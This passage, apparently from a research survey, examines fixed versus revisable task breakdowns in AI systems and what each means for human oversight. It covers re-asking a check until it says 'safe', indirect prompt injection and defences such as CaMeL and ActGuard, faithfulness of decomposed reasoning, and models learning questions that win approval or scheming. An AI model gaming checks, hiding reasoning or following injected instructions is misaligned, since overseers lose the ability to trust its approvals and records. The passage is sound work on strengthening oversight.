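The second line asks the same question about all 200 reports at once, which makes it a plain list of subquestions. The code prints only how many answers were unclear, so the model never sees the individual answers. If 3 were unclear, the model can read those reports itself. If 90 were unclear, the question was probably badly worded, and the model can try a better one on those 90 reports.

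The model fixes every step in a block of code, including any branches, before the block runs. Between blocks, it reads the output and decides what to do next, so it works sequentially. Because the session keeps its variables, the model can overwrite a list of bad answers, which counts as revision. The variables also work like Ought's pointers, because code can pass on an answer without the model reading it.

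*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses a version in which the called models can have sessions of their own, but only one level down. This version cuts off the output of each block after 20,000 characters, which forces the model to choose what to look at, as the fixed-size workspaces do in Ought's designs. The model's instructions are to pass long passages to other models instead of printing them.

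*Recursive Language Models* also includes a version where the model has the Python session but can't call other models, so it has to look through the text itself. Comparing the two versions tests whether help from other copies is useful, but it isn't much of a test of timing, since the model can read the results and change course in both. An experimenter could test timing by allowing the model only one block of code before its answer, which would force a one-piece decomposition, and keeping the rest of the system the same.

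### A shared board for many agents

When several agents work at the same time, a change of plan can affect work that others have already started. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report by the company that makes the system, describes a shared *task board* meant to limit this disruption. A lead agent splits the job into entries and assigns them to other agents. Each entry records its goal, its status, the entries it depends on, and the evidence returned so far. If a premise fails, the lead agent can cancel the entries that depend on it and keep the rest.

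For a new transit line, the board might look like this:

| Entry | Depends on | Status before | Status after the route fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Forecast passengers | – | Done | Done |
| B. Choose a route | A | Done | Reopened |
| C. Place the stations | B | Done | Invalid |
| D. Estimate tunnelling costs | B | Under way | Invalid |
| E. Compare train suppliers | – | Under way | Under way |

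If the route turns out to run through protected land, the stations and tunnelling costs have to be worked out again. The passenger forecast and the supplier comparison are unaffected.

Ought's persistent tree also limits how much work a correction causes, but the correction must pass through the parent workspace before it reaches another subquestion that used the old reply. A board that records the dependency directly can mark that subquestion immediately, but it relies on complete records. If the agent comparing suppliers had assumed a route with steep hills and nobody had recorded that dependency, the comparison would stay marked as valid.

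A checking agent can also prompt the lead agent to revise the plan. It gets one claim with its evidence and looks for a mistake, rather than solving the problem again. If it finds one, the lead agent can reopen that entry and send out a narrow follow-up. If the user corrects a fact or changes a priority during the work, the lead agent updates the affected entries. If she changes what she wants delivered, the system starts a new task but keeps any work that is still valid.

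Apodex trains its model to split tasks, delegate the parts and replan. The model first learns from recorded examples of this and then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well over a long series of actions. It therefore learns its policy for choosing and changing a breakdown, whereas in the 2018 amplification experiments a hand-written program provided the policy.

The company reports that its team of agents got the highest scores in its comparisons on two sets of problems, one in finance and one in scientific research. Its evaluation compares the full team with a simple ReAct version that gets less computation. A higher score for the team could come from the board, the training, the additional agents or the extra computation, so the evaluation can't establish that selective cancellation works better than a fixed plan.

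Agents can also work without any agreed breakdown. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study groups in which each agent decides for itself which messages to act on, pass along or ignore. They observe that such groups often duplicate work and that one agent's mistake can spread to others, which is why many designers give agents fixed roles and a fixed way to divide the task. Yang and colleagues instead let the agents divide the work as they like and record who responded to which message in a growing graph. The system checks this graph for problems, such as a lost subproblem or an agent that stopped too early, and uses it to correct the agents while they are still working. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced errors and wasted effort, particularly on difficult tasks with many agents.

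## What an overseer gains and loses when the breakdown can change

An overseer who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by the questions the system asked, the replies it got, and how they led to the conclusion. How far she can trust that record depends partly on whether the breakdown could change along the way.

### Checking the questions before anyone answers

If a model writes its whole breakdown first, the overseer can look for gaps while there are still no answers to distract her. Take the claim that 8,507 is prime. Its square root is a little over 92, so it is enough to rule out every divisor from 2 to 92:

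```
8,507 is prime.                        false
 ├─ It has no divisor from 2 to 23.    true
 ├─ It has no divisor from 24 to 46.   true
 ├─ It has no divisor from 48 to 69.   true
 └─ It has no divisor from 70 to 92.   true
```

All four subclaims are true, but 8,507 is 47 × 181, and none of the ranges includes 47. The overseer can spot the gap in the ranges without doing any division. If the model can still change the ranges, she has to check them again after every change.

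For most questions, the overseer cannot fully check that a plan is complete. Nobody can list everything that might make a transit line unsafe, for example, so the overseer can only compare the plan with what went wrong on earlier projects. Even a complete plan may include a question that no copy of the model can answer, as happens with obfuscated arguments in debate.

A fixed plan also prevents the answers from influencing the questions. If a report on the tunnel is alarming, a planner who wants the line approved can't drop the question or ask someone else. Debaters have to commit to their subclaims for a similar reason. The planner can also send each part to a worker who knows nothing about the other answers. She can still do this when she chooses her questions one at a time, but by then she has read the earlier answers, and her wording may hint at the reply she hopes for.

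The drawback of a fixed plan is that the agent can't correct mistakes in it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The service has retired the address in the plan, so an agent that can't change the plan may repeat the same call until it gives up.

The overseer can see that failure, but a bad plan that runs smoothly is harder to notice. For example, the plan might not include a question about flooding, and then a reply about the soil might mention that the tunnel lies below the water table. A fixed plan continues anyway and produces a tidy report that never considers floods. If the plan can change, whoever reads the reply can add the missing question, or abandon the breakdown if it no longer makes sense.

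### Asking again until the reply is "safe"

Revision becomes risky when the system prefers one answer to another. Suppose it can't go ahead with a design until a check says "safe", and each check wrongly says this about an unsafe design one time in five. If the system can ignore an unfavourable reply and ask again, the chance that an unsafe design gets approval within five independent tries is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

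or 67 per cent, although each check is as accurate as before. To see how much approval is worth, suppose also that half of all designs are safe, and that a check recognises a safe one nine times in ten:

| Tries allowed | Unsafe designs approved | Safe designs approved | Approved designs that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 60% |
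| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 53% |

With unlimited tries, every design eventually passes, so approval tells the overseer nothing.

She would draw a very different conclusion if she saw all the replies. The probability of getting four replies of "unsafe" followed by one of "safe" is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 per cent, for an unsafe design and 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.01 per cent, for a safe one. The sequence is therefore about 900 times as likely if the design is unsafe, but someone who saw only the last reply would take it as approval.

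The calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors. Copies of one model often make the same mistake when given the same question, in which case asking again helps little. But a planner who can reword the question or supply different background information can keep trying until a version gets the answer she wants.

Changing the design and checking the new version is different from checking the same design again. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, describes a system that produces an answer, submits it to one or more checks, and produces a new answer if any check rejects it. Let p be the share of new answers that are right, β the chance that the checks accept a right answer, and α the chance that they accept a wrong one. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

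pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so with the same figures as before, 82 per cent of accepted designs are safe whether the system accepts its first design or its tenth. Redoing the work is therefore much less worrying than repeatedly asking for a verdict on the same work.

This holds only if each attempt is genuinely new. If the system only changes a few words in the safety report, it is still submitting the old design. It may also learn from rejections what the checks tend to miss, which would raise α. Aksu therefore prefers checks such as running a program's tests, where the chance of accepting a wrong answer doesn't depend on how the system produced it. A model's judgment of quality is easier to exploit.

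### Records, limits and reviews

The simplest remedy is to record every question and reply, including abandoned ones. An append-only workspace does this by default. If workers can overwrite parts of the workspace, the overseer needs a separate log that they can't edit. She also has to make sure that whoever writes the final answer reads the record, because a worker who could inspect the whole tree through reflection might not think to look for abandoned questions. Repeated questions can also be hard to recognise. For example, "Is the tunnel safe?" and "Does the tunnel meet the usual standards?" may be two attempts to get the same approval.

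Limiting re-asking helps, but even with two tries, 36 per cent of unsafe designs pass in the example. Deciding in advance how many checks to run and how to count them works better. If the system always runs five checks and follows the majority, about 6 per cent of unsafe designs pass, compared with 67 per cent when one favourable reply is enough. About 99 per cent of safe designs still pass.

Another option is to require several checks to agree. If a design must pass two independent checks, an unsafe one gets through 4 per cent of the time. Even if the system can run the pair up to five times, about 18 per cent of unsafe designs get through, slightly fewer than with one check and no repeats. In a simulation by Aksu, two such checks raised the share of right answers from 55 to 98 per cent, and four raised it to 99.9 per cent. The simulation didn't use real language models, and checks that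 miss the same errors would help less.

The system also needs a rule for when it reaches the limit. Aksu has it decline to answer. Aksu also counts a crashed or unclear check as a rejection, because otherwise a planner could get a design approved by making the check crash or give an unclear result.

The overseer can also have someone review each change to the breakdown. The reviewer would see the old question, the proposed replacement and the reason for the change, and would judge whether the reason would be just as good if the first reply had been favourable. The reviewer could accept a replacement because the reply showed that the question was ambiguous, but not because the reply was "unsafe". The planner mustn't be able to choose a new reviewer after a refusal, or it could keep switching reviewers until one approved the change, just as it could keep replacing questions until it got a favourable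 reply.

These remedies apply to changes within one run, but selection can also happen during training. If a model writes the breakdowns and is rewarded for approval, it can learn over thousands of runs which questions tend to get the answer "safe". Each breakdown might be complete before anyone answers it, and the overseer would see nothing unusual in any single record. Bowkis and colleagues warn of a similar effect in AI-generated research, where training for human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the 2018 amplification experiments, H′ learned to imitate H's questions and got no reward for favourable answers, so it had no incentive to choose questions that would produce them.

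### Keeping outside text out of the plan

The answers themselves may come from someone who wants to change the plan. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the plan from the user's request alone and keeps it fixed while the agent works. If the user asks for a summary of Alice's latest email and a draft reply, the plan might be:

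```
#1   Find the most recent email from Alice.
#2   Summarise #1.
#3   Draft a reply based on #2.
```

This is a one-piece breakdown with placeholders. If the email contains the instruction "send all invoices to this address", that instruction cannot become a fourth step, but the email can still affect the summary and the reply.

CaMeL also has rules about what each step may do, but false information can sometimes get past those too. In one set of test tasks, it allows a payment only if the recipient came from the user. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price on a web page where an attacker has planted a much higher figure. Joe is the right recipient, so the payment could go through with the wrong amount. The rule would also block a legitimate request to pay a bill whose recipient appears only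 in an email.

A fixed plan also makes some ordinary work impossible. When an agent debugs a program, each failed test determines what it does next, and no one can list all the possible failures beforehand. The plan could include branches for the most likely failures, but then an attacker might be able to trigger a particular branch by faking an error.

Standard tests may hide this drawback. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test of such defences, require the agent to change its plan or its permissions. An agent that failed all six but completed the rest would score 94 per cent, although it might be useless for fixing programs. The attacks in these tests also don't adapt to the defence, so the results may make a system look safer than it is.

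Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents need to be able to change their plans and that a model should review each proposed change. The reviewer would receive a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, but none of the raw text from outside. In the billing example, the record might show that the service reported a retired address and that the agent proposes to use a new one. The reviewer would check whether the new address has anything to do with the user's request. By contrast, the defence Progent gives the raw text to the model that updates the plan, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model directly.

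This proposal has no experimental results, and a reviewer who never sees the outside text can't tell whether the stated reason for a change is true. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write small programs that check particular facts. Such a program could confirm that the service returned the code for a retired address, or accept a revenue figure only if it came from the right cell of a table and contained nothing but digits and punctuation.

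*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent commit to only part of its next step. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also lists the tools it might need next, before it sees the result. An auditor then compares its next choice with the list. The agent may choose a tool that isn't on the list, but the auditor can then consider whether hidden instructions might have caused the change. A worker in an amplification tree could do something similar by noting what she expects to ask next before she opens the latest reply.

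### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

All of these checks assume that the record shows how the system reached its answer. A language model's record may not, because the model can write a sensible explanation for an answer it reached for other reasons. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*.

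They compared three methods. With chain of thought, the model reasons in one text and never has to state any subquestions. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes one subquestion, answers it immediately, writes the next, and continues in the same text until it has enough information. *Factored decomposition* uses separate contexts and works as follows:

1. The model reads the original question and writes an initial list of subquestions, which may refer to one another's answers.
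2. Fresh contexts answer the subquestions that don't depend on others. Each context contains one subquestion and not the original question.
3. The model reads the answers and updates the list of remaining subquestions. It can copy a subquestion, remove it, or fill in an answer that it refers to.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it is ready.
5. The model answers the original question using all the subquestions and their answers.

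Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With both decomposition methods, the model asked what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo pouch is. With factored decomposition, the model answered the question about the pouch in a context that didn't mention a dog, so it couldn't adjust the size to suit a conclusion.

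The experiments used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, which covered general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. The researchers measured faithfulness in four ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also tried to bias the model, in one test by making "A" the right answer in every example in the prompt, and in another by having the user suggest a wrong answer.

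| Measure | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when every example answer is "A" (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
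| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

The direct answers came from a prompt with examples but no written reasoning. Higher sensitivity suggests that the model's answer depends more on its written reasoning. A drop in accuracy under bias suggests unfaithful reasoning, because none of the samples that the researchers read mentioned the bias.

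Factored decomposition did best on all four measures of faithfulness, though the researchers attributed its 2.1-point gain to noise. It was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. On the elementary science questions it got 85.7 per cent right, compared with 88.0 per cent for direct answers. An overseer might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for reasoning she can check. But its sensitivity to mistakes also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to change the conclusion.

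### Isolation and timing

Chain-of-thought decomposition and factored decomposition differ both in when the model writes its subquestions and in the context where it answers them. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes each subquestion after answering the previous one. In factored decomposition, it lists the subquestions before answering any of them and can then revise the list in limited ways. Separating the effects of timing and context would have required another version, in which the model either wrote the list first and answered it in one context, or wrote each subquestion after the previous answer but answered it in a fresh context.

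The largest increase in sensitivity to mistakes, from 9.6 per cent for chain of thought to 28.7 per cent for chain-of-thought decomposition, points to writing subquestions as the cause, since both methods use a single context. Isolation is the likelier explanation for the results with the user's wrong suggestion, because a model can't follow a suggestion that isn't in its context, regardless of when it wrote the subquestion. Timing may also have contributed, because a model that has read the suggestion and its own earlier answers can choose a next question that favours the suggestion. That would fit the 29.1-point drop for chain-of-thought decomposition, but the study didn't test it.

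Isolation also removed information the model needed. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, failed to get an answer, and asked it again without fixing the problem. In another test, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question. With factored decomposition, 14.7 per cent of answers disagreed with the user's view, compared with 4.7 per cent for chain of thought. A model that ignored those opinions would have disagreed about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count the higher rate as better faithfulness, because the subquestions probably just left out what the user believed.

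In a later study, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing isolation alone. For each of 1,433 questions, they prepared one breakdown with placeholders and checked it by hand. A model then answered the subquestions either all in one call or each in a separate call that didn't include the original question. With separate calls, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all six sets of questions, by 0.8 to 8.2 points, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on all six.

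So isolation may make stronger models less accurate even when the breakdown is correct. The comparison isn't perfect, because the single-call version also included worked examples. Madhwal and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness either, so their results show some of the drawbacks of isolation but not what an overseer gains from it.

They also used a fixed breakdown to detect wrong answers. The model answers the question once directly and once through the subquestions, and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. This worked better than standard ways of measuring a model's uncertainty. As in the unsafe design example, the system asks twice, but here the second answer can only make it more cautious.

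### Faithfulness in newer models

The 2023 figures describe one old model, and later models vary widely. Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. Earlier work had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

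It also mattered which text the overseer read. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers they gave to the user. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Young didn't split the questions, so it is unclear whether factored decomposition would still have a large advantage with these models. A model that already acknowledges nine hints in ten has less room to improve.

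Factored decomposition is also vulnerable at the last step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps. Separate contexts close that shortcut for the subquestions, but the model that gives the final answer still sees the original question, including any suggestion from the user. It could ignore the subanswers and follow the suggestion, which may explain part of the remaining 9.2-point drop. A designer who could identify the suggestion could reduce this risk by removing it before the last step.

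Faithful reasoning may still be hard for an overseer to use. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports one case with causal evidence relevant to faithfulness in which a monitor failed despite having full information about the task. In another, a monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful. To find out whether a breakdown helps oversight, researchers therefore have to test whether a person or model reading the tree can catch bad answers.

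### Correct parts that add up to a wrong answer

Even if every subanswer is correct and the record is faithful, the system can combine the subanswers wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Each paper may report its evidence correctly, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, the ten together are much weaker evidence than they seem.

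If each of ten papers had a one in five chance of being misleading, independently of the others, all ten would mislead the overseer about once in ten million cases. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that their shared theory is wrong and makes all ten misleading, the risk is at least 5 per cent. A system that could keep adding questions might commission ten more papers based on the same theory, but this would barely reduce the risk.

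Splitting up the search for shared faults doesn't fully solve this. An overseer could have helpers compare every pair of papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them appear to. Some subquestions also remain matters of judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. A breakdown still helps if these are easier to judge than the original question, but it is unknown how often they are.

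With a fixed breakdown, the overseer can notice before any results arrive that all ten papers will use the same theory, and insist that some use a different one. If she discovers the problem later, she needs to be able to revise the breakdown so that she can reopen every paper that relied on the theory and recalculate the conclusion. Neither kind of breakdown helps while nobody suspects the theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest replacing a large collection of papers with a few new ones that capture what it showed, and testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have fewer papers to check, and errors could be connected in fewer ways, but a theory behind the whole collection could still carry over into the new papers.
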